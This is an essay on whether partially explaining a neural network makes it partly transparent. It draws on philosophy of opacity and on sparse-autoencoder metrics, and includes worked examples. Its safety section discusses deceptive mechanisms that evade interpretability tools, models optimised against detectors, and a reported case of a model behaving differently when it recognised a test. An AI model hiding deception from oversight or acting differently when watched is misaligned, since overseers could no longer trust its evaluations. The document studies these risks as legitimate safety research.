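# Partial interpretability: does explaining part of a neural network make it partly transparent?

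## What structural transparency is and what interpretability methods leave unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Researchers break the network into components, work out what each one represents, and trace how they interact. Kowalska (2025) describes the goal as mapping low-level components to elements of an algorithm that people can understand, and building upward from there. Nobody has yet done this completely for a large language model, and every method leaves something unexplained. The dispute over partial interpretability is about whether explaining part of a network makes its structure partly transparent, or whether the unexplained part could hold the computation that decides the output.

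Anyone who has a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, can compute every intermediate value for any input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that this gives people all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. But these facts do not give anyone an understanding of the principles behind the model's behaviour.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

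In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency into functional, structural and run transparency. She writes about scientific computing in general, and many of her examples come from physics and climate science.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Large climate models often lack it. Their builders join sub-models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and when the joined model doesn't work properly, they add kludges, which are local patches that make the code work but have no basis in theory. After enough patches, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm its builders intended.

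Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. It requires understanding how the code as written produces the result, not just being able to read it. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

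Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that balloons carry high into the atmosphere, corrupting the measurements. Nobody could find that fault by studying the algorithm or the code.

Creel holds that each form of transparency can occur without the others, and that one alone can be enough for a given goal. For an ordinary program, a diagram of the modules and their interactions can provide structural transparency. She doubts that a similar diagram would do so for a deep network if its units were single neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. Given the weights and an image, one could trace the responses of thousands of neurons through the layers to the network's classification. One would still not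 know why the network got the image right, or how much each neuron contributed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that neurons often don't match any single meaningful role, which is why researchers have looked for better parts.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of n numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, is a point x in n-dimensional space. Most researchers now look for parts called features, which are properties that the network represents internally, and they usually model each feature as a direction in that space. Williams and colleagues warn that some writers use "feature" for the direction inside the network, while others use it for the thing in the world that the direction represents,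 such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Using "feature" for the direction and "label" for a description of what it represents helps avoid this confusion.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) state the assumptions behind this picture in *The Geometry of Concepts*. Each feature has a one-dimensional direction dᵢ. The network represents the feature by adding some amount fᵢ of that direction to the activation x, so x is the sum of all the terms fᵢdᵢ. For any token, nearly all the amounts are zero. Together these assumptions make up the linear representation hypothesis.

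A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions exactly at right angles to one another, but when n is in the thousands, it has room for many more that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, with each feature spread over many neurons.

In a toy example, two neurons represent three features as directions A, B and C, which lie in a plane 120 degrees apart and each have length 1. If only A is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto A gives 1. Projecting it onto B or C gives −½, which a threshold at zero removes, so later layers can recover A without interference. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the projection onto each falls to ½. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works when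 few features are active at once. It also makes single neurons hard to label, since both neurons in this example take part in more than one feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover features from activations. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. In an SAE, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, the middle layer is instead much wider than the layers of the model under study. The encoder turns the n numbers of x into m feature coefficients, with m larger than n. A common form is

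f = ReLU(Ex + b)

where E is a matrix and b a list of offsets, both learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = Df + c = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

The columns of the matrix D are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary, and c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the following quantity over a large number of activations:

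L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second counts the nonzero coefficients, and λ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Because a count changes in jumps, gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, so researchers penalise the sum of the coefficients instead, or keep only the k largest. Li and colleagues studied an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. The SAE has about 16,000 features, of which 41 are active on average.

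Minimising this objective leaves part of the activations unexplained, because the optimal solution omits a feature on any token where it would reduce the squared error by less than λ. A close reconstruction also does not prove that the dictionary contains the network's own features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a known right answer, nobody can verify whether a given SAE feature is genuine or an artefact of the reconstruction. Dictionaries of different sizes also divide the same activations into coarser or finer features, an effect known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true list of features, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

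### Relations between features

On Creel's account, structural transparency requires knowing how the parts interact, so a list of features provides at most part of it.

Two features co-activate when they tend to be active in the same stretch of text. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens, and grouped the features that co-activated. The features' geometry is the set of angles between their directions, regardless of which text activates them. The groups matched this geometry far better than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations on one test and 74 on another. For example, features for mathematics and computer code tend to be active together and lie near one another.

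Establishing what a feature does requires evidence of causal influence, which neither relation provides. Geiger and colleagues define a variable Y as directly influencing X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes X. To test this for a feature, researchers change its coefficient, run the rest of the network, and check whether a later feature or the output changes. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task through such influences.

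Creel argues that correlation is not enough to make a model transparent, using a 1978 model by Ray Fair in which a strong economy predicts that the party in power will win re-election. The correlation is fairly robust, but the model stays opaque until somebody explains the process behind it. Feature labels leave a similar gap because they often describe only the text that activates a feature. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both what activates a feature and how intervening on it changes the model's output. Among features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent, so a reader could not simply infer a feature's effect on the output from a description of what activates it.

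Even a causal map of features may not provide structural transparency in Creel's sense. She writes that people lack functional transparency for a deep network because they do not know how the learned algorithm produces the classification. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also treats the inability to explain why a network gives a certain output as functional opacity. Geiger and colleagues liken interpretability to the vision scientist David Marr's algorithmic level of analysis, and Creel compares functional transparency to the same level. She classes an early method of inspecting features under run transparency. Google researchers had generated images that a classifier would recognise as dumbbells, and the dumbbells had arms attached to them. On her reading, this taught the researchers about the training photographs.

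By her definitions, though, a causal map of features is structural, since she reserves that term for the analysis of a system through the relations of its constituent parts. The definitions seem the better guide, because she was writing about older methods that produced no such map. Structural transparency, then, is knowledge of a system's parts and of how their relations produce its results. A good enough map might also let someone state the algorithm, which would provide functional transparency as well.

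### Three kinds of residue

The residue of an analysis is whatever it leaves unexplained. An invented example shows the three kinds of residue. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Austria is", and the only candidate answers are Vienna and Salzburg. At some layer the activation is x = (9, 3, 3, 1). An SAE reconstructs it from three features along the first three axes, which gives x̂ = (9, 3, 3, 0). Researchers have labelled the first feature "Austria" and the second "question about a capital". The third is active on texts that seem to have nothing in common.

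*Reconstruction error* is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, here (0, 0, 0, 1). Researchers often report it as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error summed over many activations, divided by the summed squared distance of those activations from their mean. If the mean is zero, the FVU for this one activation is 1/100, because the squared error is 1 and the squared distance is 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100. Real SAEs usually leave a larger fraction unexplained. In graphs that show how features influence one another, researchers can include the error as an error node, which has no description.

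*Unrecovered performance* is what the model loses when the explained part replaces the original. Say that the later layers favour Vienna by a margin equal to a third of the second number plus twice the fourth. The real activation gives a margin of 1 + 2 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95 per cent for Vienna. The reconstruction gives a margin of 1, or 73 per cent. Ablation, which here means setting the whole activation to zero, leaves the model at 50 per cent. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so it comes to 0.05, 0.31 and 0.69 in the three cases. Loss recovered measures how far the reconstruction brings the model back from ablation to normal:

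(0.69 − 0.31) / (0.69 − 0.05) ≈ 0.59

The SAE has captured 99 per cent of the activation but only 59 per cent of the loss, because the later layers give a large weight to the small number it missed. Researchers make a similar measurement for a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Such tests bear on how well an explanation fits a model, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

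*Unlabelled features* are features in the dictionary that nobody can describe. One of the three active features in the example is unlabelled. It does not affect the choice between Vienna and Salzburg, but finding that out requires an intervention, and the feature might matter in another sentence. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for directions unrelated to the meaning of a text. One direction mostly tracked word length, but others had no clear linguistic property that they could name.

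Reducing one kind of residue can increase another. A fourth feature along the last axis would remove the reconstruction error in the example and restore the full margin. But if nobody could label it, most of the preference for Vienna would then depend on a feature that has no description.

People disagree about how much these gaps undermine the part that has been explained. On the graded view, a network becomes more transparent as the explanation covers a larger share of some stated quantity, such as variance or loss. On the threshold view, a partial explanation gives no usable transparency until we can rule out that it omits something decisive. On the purpose-relative view, whether a partial explanation is enough depends on the question it is meant to answer.

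## Philosophical and safety arguments about whether transparency comes in degrees

Much of the philosophical debate about opacity concerns computer simulations, such as climate models, which perform more calculations than anyone can follow. Later writers usually start from a 2009 definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, which says that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Transparency is the opposite of opacity, so a process is transparent only to someone who knows every relevant element.

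### Humphreys's definition and the case for degrees

The word "all" makes this an all-or-nothing notion. A process is transparent to a person who knows every relevant element and opaque to anyone else. If there are a million relevant elements, the process is as opaque to someone who knows 999,999 of them as it is to someone who knows none. By this definition, a language model is opaque under every existing analysis, and a better analysis would not change that unless it covered every relevant element.

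Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person who, by nature, cannot know all of its relevant elements. He thought most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that these definitions allow opacity to come in degrees. If a person learns more about a process over time, it seems odd to say that the process remains exactly as opaque to her as before. Two people can also know different amounts about the same process, and a person can understand one process better than another. Even essential opacity allows for degrees, since a process's opacity to a given person can fall towards a minimum, though not below it.

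The comparison over time is the most convincing of these if the person has forgotten nothing, because what she knows later includes everything she knew before. Comparing two people is harder, because if one knows the first half of a process and the other knows the second half, it isn't clear to whom the process is more opaque. San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity and whether any measure could be objective.

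He illustrates how opacity can be reduced with a pendulum. For a pendulum of length L that hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. San Pedro treats this as a problem for a numerical simulation, which is opaque on Humphreys's account. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with an exact solution,

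θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

where θ₀ is the starting angle. Anyone can read off from this formula that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, and that the size of the swing doesn't affect the time it takes. San Pedro regards the simplified process as fully transparent.

The pendulum shows that an account of part of a system's behaviour can be transparent within limits, and that it is safe to use when its errors can be bounded in advance. At an angle of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, replacing sin θ with θ introduces an error of less than 0.2 per cent. At 1 radian, about 57 degrees, the error is 19 per cent. A physicist can predict these errors because the difference between θ and sin θ is never larger than θ³/6. A sparse autoencoder has no comparable bound, and its average reconstruction error is a poor guide to what it omits on a particular sentence.

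San Pedro acknowledges that the simplification relies on expert knowledge, which may itself be opaque, so the expert may have only moved the opacity elsewhere. The same problem arises in interpretability when researchers replace activations with labelled features, because anyone who reads the labels depends on the sparse autoencoder and on whoever wrote the labels.

### Relevant elements and understanding

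Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys's definition does not specify which elements are relevant or what a person has to know about them. A person might have to know an element's function, its inputs and outputs, or whether its result is correct.

The second point leads to a dilemma for Humphreys, who wants to show that a climate simulation is opaque. If its elements are large units, such as the computation of the whole climate for a given date, they are clearly relevant, but there are few enough of them for a scientist to know their outcomes, so the simulation isn't opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody could know all of them, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant, and not knowing the irrelevant ones doesn't make the simulation opaque.

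Whether a person knows all the relevant elements of a neural network likewise depends on whether the elements are its layers, its features or its weights. A network has few layers and billions of weights, and the number of features is somewhere in between. Even if features are the right elements, there may be no single correct list of them.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, try to make the definition more exact. They treat a computation as a justification of its result, and its relevant elements as the steps of that justification. The process is opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps and cannot check all of them in a finite time. What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a processor's basic circuits can treat each circuit as a single step, and can then justify every step of a short program that prints a greeting. This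 definition is still all-or-nothing. But Durán and Formanek deny that people need transparency in order to trust a result. They think people can trust a simulation because it is reliable, and that tests, a history of success and expert knowledge can provide evidence of its reliability.

Complete knowledge of a system's elements is not sufficient for transparency, whether or not it is necessary. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant computations in a simulation and has checked each one. She may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables at the step before, without grasping that those earlier values are the reason it rose. She may also be unable to infer what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Anyone who has a network's weights but doesn't understand its output is in a similar position.

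Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands an outcome can infer how it would differ if the things that explain it were slightly different, and can also infer what differences in those things would lead to a different outcome. HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand this result, a scientist would need to be able to infer what rise the model would give with a different treatment of clouds, or what changes would lower the rise to 0.32 metres.

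A person may be able to make some of these inferences and not others, so opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart adds that people can still call something simply opaque when it is more opaque than a standard set by the context. The word "tall" works similarly, since height comes in degrees but a fairground ride has a minimum height. A safety regulator could likewise accept that transparency comes in degrees and still require a high level of it. The threshold view conflicts with this position only if it implies that progress below the required level is useless.

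One objection to Beisbart is that scientists can answer questions about changed conditions by running the simulation again. He replies that this often takes a lot of computing time, so the inference remains difficult. His reply is weaker for a language model, which people can usually rerun in seconds. A better reason to doubt that rerunning a model is the same as understanding it is that one new run gives the answer for only one change, and the person may be no better at predicting the effect of the next. After many runs people may learn to predict results, but Beisbart expects them to learn mostly the direction of an effect and not its size.

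### One traceable path and the whole system

Creel's account supports partial transparency, but she argues that a program is not transparent as a whole just because people can follow one path from input to output. That path might be the one on which the program fails immediately and prints an error message. If following it were enough, the program's transparency would depend on the luck of having one simple path. People also cannot trace every path one by one, because there is no end to the possible inputs. Understanding the whole program requires a map of its parts and the relations between them.

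LIME, a method that explains individual decisions by an opaque classifier, illustrates her claim that partial transparency can be enough for a given goal. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions for cases close to the one in question. For a medical diagnosis, the result might be a short list showing that sneezing and headache counted towards flu. A doctor could use such lists to notice strange correlations, such as a toe injury being an important sign of short-sightedness. The lists would be much less useful for finding faults in how the classifier works, because the classifier doesn't use the linear model to make its decisions.

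An explanation can be good enough for a doctor without covering the whole classifier, because whether it is good enough depends on what she needs to do. She can learn something useful about one diagnosis while the rest of the classifier stays opaque, but she cannot assume that her understanding of that diagnosis applies to all the others.

When Creel writes about partial transparency, she often means having one of her three forms without the other two, but the dispute over interpretability is about having part of a single form. The LIME example covers this too. LIME reveals only the parts of the algorithm that matter for one decision, and Creel still counts that as a type of functional transparency. She also accepts that knowing a few paths improves a person's knowledge of a system, though she calls this a weaker form of transparency.

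Opacity can also have more than one source, so removing one may not be enough. Søgaard compares this with a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences would not make it easy to read. He argues that size alone can make a model opaque. Nobody could keep track of a decision tree with millions of nested conditions, even if each condition were easy to understand. A dictionary of 16,000 features could have the same problem even if every label were correct. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes a single output easier to explain but does not help much with explaining the network's behavior in general.

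### Completeness and faithfulness relative to a question

The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that whether an explanation is complete depends on the contrast it explains. An explanation of why one thing happened instead of another has to include whatever makes the difference between the two, but it can omit the rest and still be complete.

In the invented example about the capital of Austria, the same residue matters for explaining one preference but not another. The activation was (9, 3, 3, 1), its reconstruction was (9, 3, 3, 0), and the margin for Vienna over Salzburg was a third of the second number plus twice the fourth. An explanation of why the model prefers Vienna to Salzburg therefore has to include the fourth number, which the sparse autoencoder missed. If Berlin is a third possible answer, and the margin for Vienna over Berlin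 is half the first number, or 4.5, the features explain that preference completely.

Beisbart sees a danger in making relevance depend on people's aims. If an element is relevant only to someone interested in it, a process stops being opaque to anyone who doesn't care how it works. He therefore ties relevance to the main goal of running a simulation, which is to obtain its outcome. Craver and Kaplan's approach can avoid the problem similarly. Once people have chosen a question, which parts make a difference to the answer is a fact about the network.

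A greater difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which parts of a real network matter. Researchers can sometimes test whether the residue matters without understanding it, by removing all of it at once and measuring what changes. In the example, removing the fourth number reduces the margin over Salzburg from 3 to 1 and leaves the margin over Berlin at 4.5. This result would hold only for the inputs tested, though, and the fourth number might affect the choice between Vienna and Berlin in another sentence.

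A similar issue arises with faithfulness, or how well an explanation fits a model. In 2020, the language processing researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued for grading faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing. Suppose one explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 990 out of 1,000 inputs, and another does so on 500. If a single mismatch makes an explanation unfaithful, both count as unfaithful, and a researcher can't tell from that verdict that the first is much closer.

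But a grade can hide which inputs an explanation fails on. Suppose the first explanation's ten mismatches are the only ten inputs on which the model gives dangerous instructions. That explanation is useless to somebody who wants to know when the model is dangerous, and the one with the lower grade may be better. A grade for faithfulness therefore means little without a description of the inputs on which the explanation matches the model and those on which it doesn't.

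### The argument from missed mechanisms

Most of the support for the threshold view comes from questions about safety. Developers may want to know that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving the people who oversee it. Researchers can show that such a mechanism exists by finding one, but to show that none exists they have to rule it out everywhere, including in the part of the network they have not explained. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises this difficulty with the question "How do you know you didn't just miss it?"

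Some alignment researchers conclude that most of the value of interpretability comes from being able to guarantee that nothing was missed. In their view, a tool that checks only part of a network does little to make alignment easier, and would be useful mainly as a step toward a more complete method.

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency in his 2022 "transparency and interpretability tech tree". Best-case transparency lets people learn true things about a model when the tools happen to work well. Ruling out a hidden mechanism requires worst-case transparency, because the conclusion must hold even if the mechanism is where the tools work least well.

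Partial interpretability tools may be useful against accidental faults but much less useful against deliberate concealment by the model. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's idea that developers could inspect a model before releasing it, and start again if they found that it had learned a dangerous goal. Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, thought this could help a good deal with ordinary failures, as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

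The argument from missed mechanisms is sound if the aim is certainty. It is weaker as an argument that partial explanations give no useful evidence. Suppose that developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a deceptive mechanism. They have a tool that would find the mechanism 90 per cent of the time if it were there, and that never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists falls to

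(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent

If the tool would find the mechanism only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2 per cent. The result depends on how likely the tool is to find this kind of mechanism, and coverage is a poor guide to that, as the Vienna example showed. Planting known mechanisms in a model and counting how many the tool finds would give a better estimate, although a mechanism that arose by itself in training could be harder to find than a planted one.

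The argument also covers developers who keep changing a model until the tool stops finding problems. Suppose that half of 1,000 possible designs are faulty and the tool catches 90 per cent of the faulty ones. All 500 sound designs pass, along with 50 faulty ones, so a design that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being faulty. Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 designs are sound. The tool is just as accurate, but it passes 99 faulty designs along with the 10 sound ones. A design that passes now has about a 91 per cent chance of being faulty, so the process mostly selects designs with faults that the tool cannot detect.

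The problem gets worse if developers use the tool's findings to guide their changes, because they may remove the signs it detects without fixing the fault. The tool then becomes less accurate as they continue. A partial tool is therefore most trustworthy when sound designs are common and nobody has optimised the model against it. Both conditions are doubtful for the most advanced models, so the threshold view has considerable force in the cases that most worry its supporters.

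However, even a guarantee that nothing was missed might not be enough. A model could misbehave only when two features are active together, even though each is accurately labeled and looks harmless on its own. The cause would be the relation between two explained parts, so researchers would not find it in the unexplained residue. Like Beisbart's Susan, they would know all the elements and still not understand what the model does.

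### Pragmatic and ambitious responses

In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for partial tools in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They proposed that researchers judge their methods by performance on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for something that matters to safety. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, gives an example involving Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could behave differently when it represented a situation as a test. To get a more accurate picture of its behavior, researchers removed the direction in its activations linked to this awareness. The reviewer takes the case to show that partial understanding can be enough to solve a problem.

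The experiment shows that a partial account can be useful, which is enough to refute the strongest form of the threshold view. The researchers needed to find only one direction and could leave the rest of the network unexplained. But the experiment could not rule out that the model had some other way of representing a test, so it does not give supporters of the threshold view the guarantee they want.

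The same review notes that simple methods, such as adding or removing one direction, can sometimes beat complex ones such as sparse autoencoders. This makes it harder to treat success on a task as a measure of transparency, because someone can learn that removing a direction changes a model's behaviour without learning how the network produces that behaviour. The pragmatic approach is then close to that of Durán and Formanek, who base trust on reliability and do not require anyone to follow the steps of the computation. Reliability may be a reasonable basis for trusting a climate simulation, but it is less secure for a language model that may recognise when people are testing it, because the model's behaviour in tests might not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

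Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, defended the more ambitious aim of fuller understanding in the same year. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticises the pragmatic approach, describes the ambitious programme as a slow bet that real understanding of neural networks will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. If this is right, judging every method by its immediate results could lead researchers to abandon work that would have been valuable later. Supporters of the ambitious programme can agree with the threshold view that today's explanations are too incomplete to guarantee anything, and still value them as steps towards better ones.

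The record so far gives reasons to doubt that the bet will succeed. According to *The Story So Far*, methods that had worked on simplified models failed on real language models, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results. The maps also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Researchers then gave up hope of finding one technique that would explain everything. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and claims that none of the field's findings from the past 15 years has held up.

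Such failures make a complete explanation less likely, but they don't show that people learn nothing about one part of a network from an accurate explanation of it. They matter more to someone who holds the threshold view. If usable transparency requires a complete explanation, and nobody can produce one, this kind of research would never make a large network usably transparent.

### Breadth, depth and precision

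A claim that transparency comes in degrees should specify what increases, because an explanation can improve in at least three ways. Breadth is how many of a network's parts, inputs or behaviours it covers. Depth is how fully it describes the process that produces a result. For example, an account of how earlier features cause later ones is deeper than a list of active features. Precision is how exact the explanation is. Beisbart's scientists might be able to infer that some change would increase rainfall, but not by how much. Labels can also be imprecise. *The Story So Far* mentions a feature that researchers thought meant "God", but that could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no logical connection to the idea.

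If one explanation is at least as good as another in all three respects and better in one, we can reasonably say it makes the network more transparent. Often, though, each explanation is better in a different respect. A catalogue of labels for most of a model's features is broad but shallow, while a detailed account of how the model adds two numbers is deep but narrow. The catalogue would be a better place to start looking for features related to biological weapons, and the detailed account would be better for predicting mistakes in arithmetic. Ranking them overall requires deciding how much each respect matters, which depends on what people want to know.

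Two explanations may have no clear ranking even when both describe the same four numbers. In the Vienna example, the sparse autoencoder reconstructs the numbers as (9, 3, 3, 0), while another explanation keeps only the second and fourth, giving (0, 3, 0, 1).

| | Sparse autoencoder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared activation explained | 99% | 10% |
| Loss recovered for Vienna against Salzburg | 59% | 100% |
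| Margin for Vienna over Berlin (true value 4.5) | 4.5 | 0 |

The rival misses nearly all of the activation but fully explains the preference for Vienna over Salzburg. It explains none of the preference for Vienna over Berlin, which the sparse autoencoder gets exactly right. Which of them makes the network more transparent depends on which question or quantity is of interest.

The comparison is easier when one explanation contains everything in the other and adds something true. The larger explanation then gives more knowledge of the network, as with San Pedro's person who learns more over time, but it may not give better predictions. Suppose three components add 1, 4 and −4 to the margin for some answer, so the true margin is 1. A researcher who knows only the first component and assumes the others add nothing will predict the margin correctly. After discovering the second, the researcher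 will wrongly predict a margin of 5 until someone finds the third.

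## Measuring what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually report its coverage as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or as loss recovered. A third measure converts the remaining loss into training compute. All three are averages over a lot of text, and each can make what the SAE fails to reconstruct look less important than it is.

### Three measures of coverage

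The formula for FVU is

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction of an activation x, and x̄ is the mean activation. The share of variance explained, or R², is 1 − FVU.

As the Vienna example showed, a low FVU can hide a small error that later layers weight heavily. The effect can be much larger than in that example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, 10a and 0.5b, where a and b are independent and each has variance 1. The coordinates then have variances of 100 and 0.25, so an explanation that captures only a explains 100/100.25, or 99.75 per cent, of the variance. If the next layer adds the first coordinate to 40 times the second, its output is 10a + 20b, which has a variance of 100 + 400 = 500. Only 100 of that comes from a, so the same explanation explains 20 per cent of the output's variance.

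Loss recovered avoids this problem because it depends on the model's predictions:

Loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L₀ is the loss after ablation. The score can overstate an SAE's quality because ablation raises the loss so much. Most SAEs for language models reconstruct the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. Setting it to zero removes everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

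*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed comparing the model, with the SAE's reconstruction in place, to a weaker model. Researchers estimate how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss, and report that as a fraction of the compute used to train the original. The team, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then the company's leading model. The SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to ablation, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

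A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be true. If the intact model has a loss of 2, ablation raises it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.18, then the loss recovered is (12 − 2.18)/(12 − 2), or 98.2 per cent. But loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^−0.0375, where C is the compute used to train the intact model, then the compute C′ needed to train a model with a loss of 2.18 is given by C′/C = (2/2.18)^(1/0.0375), or about 10 per cent of the original.

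The compute measure can also make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose another SAE makes no errors except on one token in 10,000, where it raises the loss by 5. The model then gives the right token about 1/150 of its usual probability, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

| Invented SAE | Average loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors on most tokens | 2.18 | 98.2% | 10% |
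| A large error on one token in 10,000 | 2.0005 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

If the model's output at that one token determines whether it deceives its user, the second SAE is worse for a safety researcher, despite its better scores. A small model and a damaged large one with equal loss may also have different abilities, since they may fail on different tokens.

### Larger dictionaries

If FVU fell steadily towards zero as dictionaries grew, people could expect to remove the residue by spending more on training. Gao and colleagues tested this by training SAEs of many sizes on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Each SAE had n features in total and allowed k of them to be active on any token. The errors fitted a formula with two terms:

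FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second stays the same. With 128 active features, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.28 for a dictionary of one million features and 0.23 for 16 million. The second term alone is 0.18, so according to this fit, no dictionary with 128 active features would explain more than about 82 per cent of the variance. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

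They were not sure at first that there should be a constant term. One explanation they offered was that activations contain some noise without any structure for an SAE to learn. The constant is better understood as an extrapolation from the dictionary sizes that the team could train. It can't be a strict mathematical limit because, as they point out, an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation, and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. Such a dictionary would be useless as an explanation, which is another reason not to judge an SAE by FVU alone.

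### Comparing the errors with random ones

How worrying a residue of 20 per cent is depends on how much it affects what the model does. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He replaced an activation with its reconstruction, then separately moved the original activation the same distance in a random direction. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, reports that the reconstruction did 2 to 4.5 times more damage in Gurnee's test, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Claflin found a ratio of about 3 in a different model.

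The gap, which had looked like evidence that SAEs systematically miss something important, disappeared in two follow-up studies that used a different baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes both studies, one by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel and the other by Heimersheim and Daniel Lee. For their baseline, the researchers moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations.

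A likely reason is that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction mostly points away from the directions the model uses, so a step along it has little effect. The difference between two real activations is a fairer comparison. By that standard, SAE errors are about as harmful as any other change of the same size in the directions the model uses.

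### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself, using publicly available SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the models and discarded the first 200 positions of each text, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. An average that includes many early tokens will therefore overstate how well an SAE reconstructs later ones. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of them to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

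For each SAE, they looked for the matrix B that made Bx as close as possible to the error x − x̂. This splits the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + e

Bx is the linear error, which a fixed linear map can predict from the activation x, and e is the remaining nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the variance of x that remains unexplained after adding Bx to the reconstruction.

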